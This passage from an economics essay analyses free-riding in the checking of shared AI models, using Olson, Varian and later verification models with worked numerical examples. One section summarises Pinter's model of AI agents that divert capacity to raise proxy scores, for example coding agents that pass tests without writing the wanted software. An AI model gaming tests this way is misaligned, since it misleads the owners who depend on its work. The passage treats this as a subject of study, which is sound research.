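Such users can even gain by giving money away. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, describe a result by Cornes and Sandler in which the people who pay nothing transfer income to the only person who pays, and everyone ends up better off. Suppose one person has an income of 10 and nine others have 4 each, with satisfaction still equal to x × G. The rich person pays 5 for the good and the others pay nothing, so each of the nine has a satisfaction of 4 × 5 = 20. If each of them gives 1 to the rich person, the rich person's income rises to 19 and their payment for the good rises to 9.5. Each of the nine then has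 a satisfaction of 3 × 9.5 = 28.5. But anyone who gave 1 alone would end up with 3 × 5.5 = 16.5, so none of them would start. The scheme also depends on the rich person spending half of each gift on the good. If income effects were close to zero, the rich person would keep the money.

*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports a laboratory experiment that tested neutrality by redistributing income among group members without warning, making incomes more equal in some groups and less equal in others. Total payments towards the collective good did not change, as Warr's theorem predicts, but individuals adjusted their payments by less than the theory predicts. Both findings can be true if the people who gained money raised their payments too little and the people who lost money cut theirs too little, so that the errors cancelled out. A small user that added checking of its own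 might then crowd out less of the large actor's checking than the theory implies, because the large actor would respond too little and no opposite error would offset this.

### Whether a larger group checks less

Olson claimed that a larger group falls further short of its optimum and also ends up with less of the collective good. The shared-model example supports the first claim. When another 100 small users adopt the model, the optimum rises, but the large actor does no more checking than before.

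Each of the 75 original users still suffers $8,000 of harm a year, so the newcomers have made none of them worse off. The newcomers also suffer $8,000 each, or $800,000 in all, which the large actor ignores when it decides how much to check. Nobody has cut back on checking, but the gap widens because there is more harm worth preventing.

Varian finds the same pattern when all members are identical. As the group grows, the total stays the same while the optimum rises. In his model, a new member can never reduce the total, but it can raise it if its benefit-cost ratio is higher than that of every existing member, for instance because checking costs it less.

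Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, disputed Olson's claim that larger groups get less. According to Chamberlin, Olson had considered only the case without income effects, in which members cut their own contributions by one unit for every unit they receive from others. With income effects they cut back by less, so each newcomer's contribution raises the total a little. Congestion works against this increase when additional members leave less of the benefit for each. Chamberlin found that the total falls with group size for what Olson called *exclusive* goods, such as a high market price, where one firm's additional sales reduce another's. It rises for *inclusive* goods, which newcomers can enjoy without taking anything from the others, and published faults in a shared model are a good of this kind.

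Suppose the formula is x × G and every member has an income of 1. One member alone provides 1/2, which is also the optimum. Two members together provide 2/3, while the optimum is 1, and nine provide 0.9, while the optimum is 4.5. The total never reaches 1 however many members join, but the optimum grows by 1/2 with each of them. A larger group therefore gets more, as Chamberlin said, but falls further short of the optimum, as Olson said.

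Part of the disagreement comes from not distinguishing two ways a group can grow. The newcomers so far have brought their own stakes, but a group also grows when the same total stake is divided among more members. If the large actor in the example split into 25 companies with $1 million at stake in each, there would be 100 users, each with 1% of the total stake. Checking would fall from 4,828 hours to 1,609, and the remaining harm would rise from $800,000 to $20 million. Olson's pessimism fits this kind of growth well. The group using a popular AI model grows mostly by attracting new users, although a developer or government that withdrew from checking could leave the rest in the position of those 100 small users.

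These models of voluntary payment also predict real donors' behaviour poorly. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in the model, the fraction of people who contribute shrinks towards zero as the economy grows. Charitable giving doesn't follow that pattern, and Andreoni concluded that the model has little if any predictive power unless it includes other motives for giving. Full Fact and the Mount Sinai team both published their checks of chatbots, though probably neither had the largest stake in the models it tested. The theory is more convincing for companies that buy checking to reduce their own losses.

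### Flat and matched payments

If the small users agree to pay for checking, the result depends on how they pay. A *flat* payment buys a fixed amount of checking, whatever the large actor does. A *matched* payment covers part of the cost of each hour of checking the large actor buys.

Flat payments do not raise the total at first. If the small users each pay $8,000 and jointly fund 3,000 hours, the large actor cuts its own checking to 1,828 hours, and the total stays at 4,828. The total rises only when the small users fund more than 4,828 hours, which costs them $966,000. At 5,000 hours, they would spend $1 million for a gain of 172 hours, or about $5,800 per additional hour. Income effects would weaken this result, since the large actor would put some of its savings back into checking.

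Even small matched payments increase the hours bought because they lower the large actor's price per hour. If the small users pay 50% of each hour's cost, the large actor pays $100 per hour and buys 5,521 hours. If they pay 75%, the split meets Olson's condition for reaching the social optimum, and the large actor buys all 6,215 hours.

Olson's condition applies only to additional units, so the small users don't have to match the hours the large actor would have bought anyway. This matters a great deal to them, as the table shows for the example with 75 small users. It gives each party's annual spending on checking and compensation plus the harm it still bears.

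| Arrangement | Hours of checking | Cost to large actor | Cost to each small user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small users pay nothing | 4,828 | $1,166,000 | $8,000 |
| Small users fund 3,000 hours | 4,828 | $566,000 | $16,000 |
| Small users pay 75% of every hour | 6,215 | $361,000 | $14,400 |
| Small users pay 75% of each hour after the first 4,828 | 6,215 | $1,085,000 | $4,800 |
| Large actor compensates small users for all harm | 6,215 | $1,443,000 | $0 |

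Matching every hour produces the right amount of checking but leaves each small user $6,400 worse off than free-riding does, so small users would have good reason to refuse. Matching only the hours after the first 4,828 makes everyone better off. But this requires knowing how much checking the large actor would have done unaided, and the large actor benefits if others believe the figure is low.

Each small user would still prefer that the other 74 paid. If one of them left the scheme that matches only the later hours, the large actor's price for those hours would rise from $50 to $52, and it would stop checking 39 hours sooner. The user that left would suffer about $80 more harm but save $2,800 in payments. Olson thought large groups need compulsion or some separate reward to overcome this problem. A friendly critic suggested asking members to pledge money, with the pledges taking effect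 only if nearly all of them signed. Olson replied that a member would still have no reason to sign unless its own pledge decided the outcome. If every signature were necessary, each member could hold out for a bribe.

Governments can pay for a match out of taxes, and Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, studied when this works. In their first model, the government refunds a fraction β of each contribution and raises the money by charging each person a fixed share, *s*, of the total bill. A contributor who gives another dollar gets β back but pays sβ more in tax, so the net cost of that dollar is 1 − β(1 − s). They proved that a higher subsidy rate always increases the total supply if people want more of both the collective good and private goods as they grow richer. The price a contributor faces therefore depends on their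 share of the tax. If the large actor in the shared-model example paid a quarter of the tax, a 75% subsidy would cut its price for an hour to $87.50, not $50, and it would buy 5,655 hours.

In another of their models, subsidies have no effect. The government collects a fixed tax from each person, uses it to pay the subsidies and spends the rest on the collective good. Suppose the small users set up a similar fund of $300,000, which pays 75% of the cost of the large actor's hours and spends the rest on its own checking. For each extra hour the large actor buys, it pays $50 and the fund pays $150. The fund then has $150 less for its own checking, so it buys three-quarters of an hour less. The large actor has paid $50 for a net gain of a quarter of an hour, or $200 an hour, the same as without the subsidy. A subsidy changes the large actor's decision only if the money for it would not otherwise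 have gone to checking.

Andreoni and Bergstrom also found that this neutrality fails once someone's tax exceeds what they would have given voluntarily. Small users would have given nothing, so any tax on them passes that limit. While the large actor is still paying, how much the total rises depends on income effects. The shared-model example has no income effects, so the total doesn't rise until taxes have replaced all of the large actor's spending.

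The large actor would also choose the optimum if it had to pay for the harm that other users suffer. Varian proposes a fine equal to that harm, charged to whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply. With the fine, the person's payoff becomes

v1 × P − v2 × (1 − P) − c1 × x1

and the best amount of effort is where (v1 + v2) × P′ equals c1, which is the condition for the social optimum. In the shared-model example the large actor would do 6,215 hours of checking and pay $150,000 for the harm that remained. The small users would pay nothing towards the next hour, but the large actor would buy it anyway, because each dollar of harm it prevented would save somebody's loss that it would otherwise have to cover.

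The money can go to the injured users as compensation without changing this result, since they would do no checking at the optimum either. Varian warns that payments that exceed the harm could tempt people to get injured, and that every failure might bring a crowd of plaintiffs who each seek as much as possible. The rule also fits a large actor better if it is the developer, which can usually check and repair its own model more cheaply than its customers can. If the large actor is a hospital group that only uses the model, it would be strange to charge it for a bank's losses because it had not looked hard enough for faults in someone else's product, and the group could avoid the charge by doing no checking at all.

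## How the order of moves, the kind of checking and side benefits change the result

When everyone decides at the same time, the large actor does all 4,828 hours of checking. If it could announce beforehand that it would do none, and stick to that, another user might do the checking instead, but for fewer hours. The total hours of checking also depend on whether different users' hours add up, and on whether checking gives the user who does it a benefit that nobody else shares.

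### When the large actor decides first

Suppose one user with a 20% stake replaces 20 of the 75 small users. If everyone decides at once, the large actor still does all the checking and bears a total of $1.17 million in checking costs and remaining harm. The user with the 20% stake suffers $160,000 of harm.

If the large actor instead decides first and cannot change its decision, it commits to doing no checking. The second user sees that nobody else will check and does 4,605 hours, the best amount for a user with a 20% stake. The remaining loss rises from $800,000 to $1 million, but the large actor bears only a quarter of this loss and pays for no checking. Its total cost falls from $1.17 million to $250,000, while the second user's rises to $1.12 million.

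Varian (1990), in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, worked out the general rule for two parties without income effects. Whoever goes first does either no checking or the full amount it would do alone. Anything in between is wasted, because it only replaces hours of checking that the other party would have done. If the party with the smaller stake goes first, it does nothing, and the total amount of checking is the same as when both decide at once. If the party with the larger stake goes first, the total is the same or lower.

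The large actor gains by doing nothing only if the next-largest user has enough at stake. If that user's share of the stakes is F2, its checking would leave a loss of c/(k × F2), or $200,000 divided by F2. The large actor's 25% share of that loss is less than $1.17 million when F2 is above about 4.3%.

| Second-largest stake | Large actor's cost if it does nothing | Its choice | Hours of checking | Remaining loss |
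|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 million | Check | 4,828 | $0.8 million |
| 4% | $1.25 million | Check | 4,828 | $0.8 million |
| 5% | $1 million | Do nothing | 3,219 | $4 million |
| 10% | $0.5 million | Do nothing | 3,912 | $2 million |
| 20% | $0.25 million | Do nothing | 4,605 | $1 million |

The damage is greatest when the second-largest stake is just above the threshold. At 5%, the large actor saves $166,000 by not checking, and the group suffers an extra $3.2 million of harm. In the original example, where nobody else has more than 1%, the large actor would check even if it went first.

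The threshold also depends on how quickly checking finds faults. On the power-law curve with *a* = 1, it is about 6.9%. In one of Varian's examples, where the value of the good grows with the logarithm of its amount, the second party must care at least 37% as much as the first. A 4.3% stake falls short of that, because it is only 17% of the large actor's stake.

The large actor, with a 25% stake, would pay up to $916,000 to go first, and the second user, with a 20% stake, would pay up to $961,000. Varian proved that the party with the smaller stake always bids more for the first move, because winning lets it free-ride on the party that does more checking. Auctioning the first move would therefore restore the 4,828 hours.

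AI developers usually go first without any auction, because customers get a model only after its developer has decided how much to test it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a similar sequence. A regulator sets a minimum safety standard, the developer of a general-purpose model chooses its safety and performance, and specialist companies then adapt it. A weak standard that applies only to the specialists can backfire. Suitable standards for both the developer and the specialists commit each side to its part and raise safety and performance above their levels without regulation. The checking example suggests one way a rule for customers alone could backfire, since a developer that knows its customers must check has less reason to check the model itself.

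In Varian's model, each of the two parties knows how much the other has at stake. Bag and Roy's *On Sequential and Simultaneous Contributions under Incomplete Information* shows that when each party knows only its own valuation, contributing in turn can raise the expected total contribution. One possible reason is that a user who sees how little the others did can fill the gap, rather than guess and perhaps wrongly leave the work to them.

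### Whether the others would believe it

Standing aside works only if the large actor can commit to it. After the second user's 4,605 hours, one more hour would save the large actor $250 and cost it $200, so it would be tempted to add another 223 hours. A second user who expected this would do nothing and let the large actor supply all 4,828.

Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that a large ally could make such a threat believable. The United States, for example, could have threatened to stop spending on defence unless its NATO allies paid more. But if the Soviet Union was as dangerous as American policy assumed, it might have conquered the United States before the allies responded, and the money saved would have been of little use. A large ally also loses more than a small one by withholding its forces, and it has less to gain, because a small ally would add little even if it gave in.

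The same imbalance appears in the shared-model example. Suppose the large actor and the second user each refuse to check until the other does, and that harm builds up evenly through the year. The large actor loses about $68,000 a day and the second user about $55,000. Winning is worth $916,000 a year to the large actor, so a 14-day stand-off would cost it a full year's gain. The second user could hold out for 17 days. The large actor can expect even less from a stand-off with a user who has a 1% stake, since that user would never do more than 1,609 hours of checking.

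But these losses are easier to recover from than a conquest. A company can resume checking next month, and if winning would settle the matter for several years, a few weeks of harm might be worth accepting. A company could also make its refusal more believable by dismissing its testing staff, or by publishing a fixed annual budget before other users set theirs. People may resist such tactics even when doing so costs them money. In a two-person experiment, *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009) found that people gave less in total when they gave in turn than when they gave at the same time, but some second givers punished first givers who had given little.

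A more believable threat for a large customer is to check the model and keep the findings to itself. It would lose nothing by carrying out this threat, because it would still get the full benefit of its own work. A developer is less able to make the same threat, because a repair to the model normally reaches every customer.

Commitment can also raise the total if the parties commit to paying rather than to doing nothing. In another of Varian's games, each of two parties first names the share of the other's costs that it will cover, and then both decide how much to contribute. In the only equilibrium, they contribute the amount that is best for the two of them together. With stakes of 25% and 20%, the large actor would pay $111 of each hour's cost and the second user $89, and they would buy 5,416 hours. That is still 799 hours below the social optimum, because neither counts the benefit to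 the 55 remaining small users.

### Pooled hours, single findings and separate deployments

If a bank spends 100 hours testing one set of prompts and a hospital spends 100 hours on another, they can pool their results and learn what 200 hours of testing would reveal. Varian calls this case *total effort*, and the example has assumed it so far. He compares it to a city wall whose strength depends on the combined work of all the builders. In the *weakest-link* case, the wall is only as good as its lowest section, so the city's safety depends on the smallest effort. In the *best-shot* case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters, so its safety depends on the largest effort.

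Checking a mathematical proof is close to best shot, because one convincing demonstration of an error is enough for everybody and a reader who gives up halfway adds nothing to it. Two people who each read half the proof may both miss a flaw that appears only when someone compares the halves. In February 2026 OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company at first thought the attempt at problem 2 was probably correct, but decided it was wrong after reading the official commentary and further analysis from the community.

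Someone still has to do that reading, and for a later round of First Proof the organisers paid expert graders. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the team, told Scientific American that grading an AI's solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

Varian concludes that best shot gives the same result as total effort, with the party that has the highest ratio of benefit to cost doing everything. But the example with a 20% user has a second equilibrium, in which that user does 4,605 hours and the large actor does none. Because only the largest single effort counts, the large actor can't improve the result by adding 223 hours. It would have to do all 4,828 hours itself, spending $966,000 to reduce its own harm by $50,000. A large actor can therefore free-ride in best-shot checking just because it expects someone else to do the work, even if nobody has committed to anything in advance.

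This fits *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983), which found that best shot tends to worsen the undersupply of a collective good. Income effects can also contribute. In the earlier example of three people with incomes of 1, 2 and 3, the two richer people together supplied 5/3. If only the largest payment counted, the middle person's 1/3 would add nothing, and the richest person would supply 3/2 alone.

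Each deployment needs its own check when a model's accuracy depends on where people use it. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model's second version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. They measured how often the model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not. This ranged from 82% in Michigan to 92% at MetroHealth in Cleveland.

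The score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off, it would have missed more cases. Each health system had tuned the model on its own past patients, which may explain part of the difference. But the accuracy of the original, untuned version varied even more, from 65% to 84%. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* also found that Epic's models did worse in hospitals than in the company's own reports, and that their accuracy varied widely.

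Emory's hours of checking therefore can't replace Michigan's. If a missed check harms only the hospital's own patients, local checking isn't a collective good, and no hospital can free-ride on another's. Local checking becomes a weakest-link problem when the deployments depend on one another. For instance, several companies might use AI to prepare successive parts of the same safety document, which is reliable only if every company has checked its own part.

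Suppose all 76 users in the original example form such a chain, so that protection depends on whoever checks least. A small user wants to check for at most 1,609 hours. The large actor would gain nothing by checking its own deployment for longer than that, so everyone checks for 1,609 hours and $20 million of harm remains. The large actor bears $5 million of this.

The optimum is also lower, at 1,884 hours per user, because each step up in protection now takes an hour from each of the 76 users and costs $15,200. That optimum would leave $15.2 million of harm. Users do 85% of the optimal hours, compared with 78% when hours add up. Hirshleifer also found a milder undersupply in weakest-link cases, and Varian showed that it disappears if everyone has the same stake and costs. A user who does too little in a weakest-link group weakens its own protection, and nobody else can make up for it.

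A chain can still do far worse than this, because if every user expects the others to stop at 500 hours, each has reason to stop there too. Deciding in a fixed order solves this problem, since the first user knows the rest will match its hours, up to 1,609.

It does not help with a user who has too little at stake. For a user with only $100,000 at risk, the first hour of checking would cost $200 and save $100, so that user would do none, and nobody else's checking would protect the chain. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that well-resourced American health systems evaluate predictive models more often than rural hospitals and those in deprived areas, though this may reflect differences in means more than in stakes. The large actor could pay for the missing checks. Covering 1,609 hours for one such user would cost it $322,000 and spare it about $20 million of harm. But it would not pay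 to raise all 75 small users above 1,609 hours, because the next hour at every deployment would cost $15,200 and save the large actor only $5,000.

Liability also has to work differently. If the developer compensated everyone for all harm, as in the total-effort case, users would have no reason to check their own deployments. Varian's solution is a negligence rule. A court would set the standard of care at 1,884 hours, and any user who did less would have to pay for the losses it caused others.

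### When the cheapest checker has a smaller stake

When hours add up, the party with the highest ratio of stake to cost does all the checking, and it need not be the party with the most at stake. If the user with a 20% stake had specialists who could check the model for $100 an hour, while everyone else still paid $200, it would want 5,298 hours of checking. The large actor would want only 4,828, so the user would do all the work. The total would rise by 470 hours and the remaining loss would fall to $500,000. At $100 an hour, any user with more than a 12.5% stake would take over from the large actor. A user with the same hourly cost but a smaller stake would do nothing, like the small user with cheap specialists in the earlier example.

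Olson and Zeckhauser (1967) argued in *Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency* that when members act separately, the wrong ones often supply the collective good. In one of their examples, vaccinating person B protects both A and B, while vaccinating A protects only A, so moving vaccinations from A to B produces more protection from the same number of doses. Similarly, an hour of AI checking can protect more people when the developer does it, because a developer's repair protects every user, while a customer's private workaround protects only that customer.

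Olson and Zeckhauser suggested that allies should specialise. The United States might provide missiles, Britain ships and Turkey infantry. For a shared model, hospitals could check medical answers and banks could check financial ones, each relying on the other's results for checks it does badly itself. But allies often prefer to be self-sufficient, and a hospital may not want its safety to depend on a bank's testing budget.

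Setting the payments for such exchanges is also hard. Olson and Zeckhauser considered a seemingly fair rule under which each member pays the others whatever their contributions are worth to it. The rule leads members to supply too much of the good. A member who supplies another unit receives that unit's full value to the group, and also owes less for the others' units, because each of those is now worth less to it.

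### Gains that only the checker gets

An expensive checker may still be the right choice if checking brings it other benefits. When Portugal raised troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola, it may also have strengthened NATO. Olson and Zeckhauser used this case to argue that private gains from military spending make an alliance's forces larger and spread the costs more evenly. They concluded, oddly, that growing distrust among allies need not weaken the alliance, because allies who fear one another keep bigger armies even though they coordinate less well.

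A developer that checks its model may learn how to build a better one, and a hospital that checks a sepsis model can set its own alerts more accurately. If each hour of checking brings the large actor $100 of private value, its net cost falls to $100 an hour, and it buys 5,521 hours instead of 4,828. The social optimum also rises, from 6,215 hours to 6,908, because the private value is a gain to society too. The shortfall stays at 1,386 hours because it doesn't depend on the cost of an hour.

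The missing hours cause less harm, though, because they would have come later, when fewer faults remain. The large actor now leaves $400,000 of harm, compared with $100,000 at the optimum. The excess is $300,000, half of the earlier $600,000.

A developer may earn the extra $100 an hour by using its test results to take customers from a rival. If the rival's loss cancels out this gain, the social optimum stays at 6,215 hours and the shortfall drops to 693 hours.

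Private gains to small users have much less effect on the total. If those gains led small users to check the model and publish the results, the large actor would cut its own checking by the same number of hours. The total would rise only if the small users together did more than 4,828 hours of checking, or if the large actor's hours could not replace theirs.

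## Economic models of AI verification

Olson wrote about lobbyists and allies, and Varian about programmers and system administrators. Researchers have since modeled how people decide whether to check AI. Their models reach different conclusions about whether people check too little, mainly because they make different assumptions about how one user's checking affects the others. None of the four models below has users with unequal stakes in the same AI system, so they are more useful for questioning the assumptions of the 76-user example than for confirming its results.

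### Countless equal deployers

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of getting work done by AI is falling much faster than the cost of checking that work. In their model, checking a task costs more when mistakes take longer to show up, and less when the checker has more experience. For example, people can judge a chat reply in seconds, but a bad corporate strategy may take years to fail.

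Let *L* be the amount of work that AI does, *τ* the fraction of it that matches what people intended, and *s* the share that people can afford to verify. Then

unverified harm = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

If AI does a million tasks, 90% of them match people's intentions and people can verify 60%, then 40,000 tasks are both wrong and unverified.

The model has infinitely many identical deployers, which are companies that use AI. Each chooses an amount of checking effort, *v*, at a private cost κ(v), and each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. A larger total effort, *V*, raises *s* for everyone, because checking produces precedents, tools and safety knowledge that other companies can use. This collective good is broader than a list of one model's faults, since it also helps companies that use other models.

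Each deployer bears only a fraction θ of the social cost of unverified harm. It therefore stops where

κ′(v) = θ × (1 − τ) × L × ds/dV

The left side is the cost of one more unit of effort. On the right, ds/dV is how much that unit raises the verifiable share, and multiplying ds/dV by (1 − τ) × L gives the harm that the unit prevents. A planner acting for everyone would set θ to 1. Because κ′ rises with effort, any smaller θ leads to less checking than is optimal, and checking approaches zero as θ does.

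θ occupies the same place as the stake share *F* in Olson's equation, but it has a different source. *F* depends on a member's size. θ depends on how much of the damage the law makes a deployer pay for. One company among infinitely many has a negligible stake in the total, so in this model liability is what keeps anyone checking.

### Adding a large actor

Suppose one company bears 25% of the harm, countless others share the rest, and there is no liability. The others still do no checking. The large company has a θ of 0.25, so it does some checking but still stops too early. If every hour of checking costs $200, the total is again 4,828 hours.

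Catalini and colleagues, however, assume rising costs, which can change who does the checking. The table compares three cost patterns using the earlier example, which has one large actor, 75 small users with 1% stakes each, and exponentially falling returns.

| Cost of a user's own hours | Large actor's hours | Each small user's hours | Total | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 for every hour | 4,828 | 0 | 4,828 | 6,215 |
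| $200 at first, rising by 5 cents an hour | 4,120 | 0 | 4,120 | 6,194 |
| Almost nothing at first, rising by 5 cents an hour | 1,459 | 58 | 5,837 | 9,663 |

In the middle row, the large actor does two-thirds of the optimal hours instead of 78%. The best plan would spread the work over all 76 users to keep each user's costs low, but the large actor has to do all of it at rising cost.

In the bottom row, the small users also check, because their first hours cost almost nothing. Everyone checks in proportion to their stake, so the large actor does a quarter of the hours. It still bears 89% of the total cost, because its later hours cost much more than anyone else's.

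Free-riding lowers total checking in this case. If the 75 small users stopped, the large actor would raise its checking to 4,673 hours, but not by enough to replace theirs, and the remaining harm would rise from about $290,000 to $930,000. The earlier result that small users' checking adds nothing therefore depends on their hours costing as much as the large actor's. That assumption is reasonable if small users have to write test cases and hire experts, but less so if their staff already read the model's answers and could report the mistakes they notice.

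Catalini and colleagues also warn against relying on AI to make checking cheaper. If the checker has the same blind spots as the model it checks, companies may believe they are verifying more while important errors get through. In the shared-model example, a fall in the hourly price from $200 to $60 would then buy more hours of checking, but each hour might find fewer faults.

### Too little checking with nothing shared

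People can check too little even when nobody else benefits from their checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a single worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system, or give it to the system and check the answer. If the worker catches an error, they redo the task. The employer wants good results but does not control how the worker gets them.

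In the model's illustrative example, the AI system gets 65% of tasks right and the worker gets 75% right. Getting a task right rather than wrong is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. Checking with full effort costs 1 unit. If doing the task by hand costs the worker 2.5 units, the model's formulas imply that the worker gives every task to the AI and checks nothing unless full effort would catch more than 26% of the system's errors. Once the AI has done the task, the employer would gain from some checking by any worker who could catch more than about 4% of the errors.

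A worker who could catch 15% of errors would therefore let them all through. As in Olson's result, this happens because the person who decides how much to check bears only part of the loss. But here the worker has no other users to rely on for checking.

Better AI can make the worker less careful, because there are fewer errors to find. If the system got 85% of tasks right, the worker would start checking only if full effort caught more than 45% of its errors. Huang and colleagues also find that a small change in a worker's skill can make the worker switch suddenly from doing every task by hand to delegating all of them, so an employer may get little warning before human scrutiny disappears.

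### When owners buy too much checking

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, finds that companies acting separately sometimes spend too much on verification. In this model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. An agent can divert some of this capacity, *b*, from useful work to raising a *proxy score*. A coding agent might, for example, pass a performance test without writing the software that the firm wanted. The agent maximises

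m × profit + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

Here *m* is the fraction of profit the firm can expect to keep, given the risk of an economy-wide loss. ψ is the weight the agent gives its proxy score, and b₀ sets how quickly the gains from further diversion run out.

Owners can reduce ψ by paying for verification. Hidden tests, for instance, make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that only appears to work. Verification of intensity *x* multiplies ψ by e^(−x), and its cost rises with the square of *x*. In Pinter's numerical example, firms choose an intensity of about 0.81, which cuts ψ from 0.3 to 0.13, but agents still divert 37% of their capacity.

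A firm's verification affects only its own agent, and no test results pass between firms, but all the firms hire from the same labour market. When one owner verifies more, its agent does more useful work, so the firm wants more workers to go with it. If all owners verify more, they compete for the same workers and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, and the agents go back to diverting some of their capacity. In the numerical example, each owner expects extra verification to recover 0.37 units of capacity per unit of intensity, but it recovers only 0.34 when all owners verify more.

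Each owner therefore overestimates what verification will achieve. If this were the only effect, a slight cut in verification by all firms would make people better off. This is the opposite of Olson's prediction, because one firm's spending harms the others.

Common risk works in the other direction. Pinter assumes that the chance of an economy-wide loss is

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where *X* is total diversion and ξ measures how dangerous it is. One way this could happen is that several firms rely on the same software service and one firm's agent disrupts it for all of them. An owner that restrains its agent then protects other firms too, so verification becomes partly a collective good. Owners ignore this benefit because each is too small to affect the total risk noticeably.

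Whether owners buy too little verification depends on whether the wage effect or the risk effect is larger. In the numerical example, there is a 4.3% chance of losing half of all output. Putting its values into Pinter's formulas shows that each extra unit of verification by everyone changes human welfare by −0.006 through wages and +0.024 through risk, so owners buy too little. If ξ were less than about a quarter as large and firms' choices stayed roughly the same, the chance of a common loss would be below about 1% and owners would buy too much.

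Shifting a little money from AI capacity to verification, starting from the amounts firms choose themselves, raises welfare whenever diversion adds to the common risk and the feedback between the two is not too strong. Useful output stays roughly the same because there is less capacity but it is better controlled, while diversion and the risk of a common loss both fall.

The model in Pinter's paper has no large buyer of verification. Its only large party is an AI controller that directs the agents of many firms and may divert more or less than independent agents would. A firm with a 25% stake would take into account some of the reduction in common risk from its verification, but also the increase in its own wage bill, so it might buy more or less verification than small firms do.

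### How a failed test can mislead other users

Cheredina and Lukyanov (2025), in *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade*, give a reason to doubt the 76-user example's assumption that every published hour of checking helps everyone. They describe firms that use machines of the same design and decide, one after another, whether to replace them. Companies deciding whether to drop a shared AI model could be in the same position.

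Each firm knows how well its own machine has worked, and this experience points to the right decision with probability *q*. The firm also sees which earlier firms ran tests, what they found and what they decided, but not how well their machines had worked. A test proves a fault with probability *p* if the design is faulty, and never finds one in a sound design. A sponsor pays a reward for proof of a fault. Making the right decision is worth 1 to each firm.

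Suppose a fault is as likely as not and *q* is 3/4. If the first firm's machine works badly, the firm puts the chance of a fault at 75% and replaces it. The next firm can infer that the first machine worked badly. Even if its own machine works well, the two experiences cancel out, and under the model's rule for ties, it replaces the machine too. Every later firm does the same. This is an *information cascade*, in which firms copy their predecessors whatever their own experience, so others learn nothing new from their decisions.

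Now suppose firms can run a test that costs 0.7, detects a real fault half the time and earns a reward of 2 if it finds one. The first firm would replace its machine whatever the test found, but it runs the test for the reward. If the test finds nothing, the odds of a fault drop from 3:1 to 3:2. Two more firms whose machines happen to work well bring the odds down to 1:6. After that, even a firm whose machine performs badly keeps it and doesn't think a test is worth the cost. If the design is faulty, the test that missed the fault has helped to turn a correct consensus into a wrong one.

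Making tests available raises the chance that firms settle on keeping a faulty machine from 1/13, or 8%, to about 14%, but cuts the chance that they needlessly replace a sound one from 4/13, or 31%, to zero. The average error falls from 19% to 7%, so firms gain overall if the two mistakes are equally harmful. But if missing a fault does more than about 4.8 times as much harm as a needless replacement, the tests make firms' decisions worse on balance. A hospital that relies on a model for triage could easily be in that position, since switching to another model may do far less harm than sending emergency patients home.

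More testing can also reduce missed faults. When *q* is 2/3 and a test costs only 0.2, a reward of 0.25 cuts the chance of missing a real fault from 1/7 to 1/9. A reward of 0.5 cuts it less, to 1/8. The table gives the results for a range of rewards.

| Reward for proof | Real fault missed | Sound machine replaced | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests available | 14% | 43% | 29% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 22% | 11% | 17% |
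| Above 0.2, up to 0.45 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Above 0.45, up to 1 | 12.5% | 0% | 6% |
| Above 1, up to 2.6 | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The average error falls at every step, but the chance of missing a real fault goes up and down. When the reward passes 0.45, firms that would have correctly joined others in replacing their machines start testing instead. Usually a firm then proves the fault, but sometimes the tests miss it and later firms conclude that the machines are sound.

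Each of these firms reasons sensibly. A test that finds no fault is evidence that there is none, but the evidence is weak if the test misses half of all faults. The Mount Sinai study of ChatGPT Health could easily have missed a fault in this way. If the team had not tried adding normal laboratory results to the patient's story, it would have concluded that the suicide crisis banner worked.

A large actor could reduce this danger by repeating its tests. Five independent tests that each catch a fault half the time would all miss it only 3% of the time. In the example with a reward of 2, the model's firms run an average of only 1.7 tests when the fault is real, because each firm acts only once and ignores what later firms could learn. Small users may therefore be safer relying on one thorough checker than on a series of brief checks by other small users.

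Cheredina and Lukyanov do not work out the socially best amount of testing, so their model can't show whether firms test too little. However, testing can go on forever in the model if tests sometimes report a fault that isn't there and the sponsor pays for every positive report. Firms may then keep collecting rewards for a fault that everyone already believes in. In the example with a reward of 2, the chance that testing never stops when the fault is real exceeds one in four, even if false alarms are extremely rare. An AI developer that pays for fault reports would avoid this by paying only for new faults.

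### Which assumptions have been measured

The best-supported assumption is that different AI systems make the same mistakes. The study of correlated errors described earlier measured this directly, and it supports Catalini and colleagues' warning about using AI to check AI. Catalini and colleagues do not estimate their cost curve, the value of θ or how much one company's effort helps another.

Pinter cites studies in which coding agents' measured success differed from what people wanted, which is evidence that agents pursue proxy scores. A single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike provides evidence that a fault in shared software can spread widely. Researchers detected network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals immediately after the update. That was an ordinary software failure, so it is weak evidence of how often AI agents would cause one.

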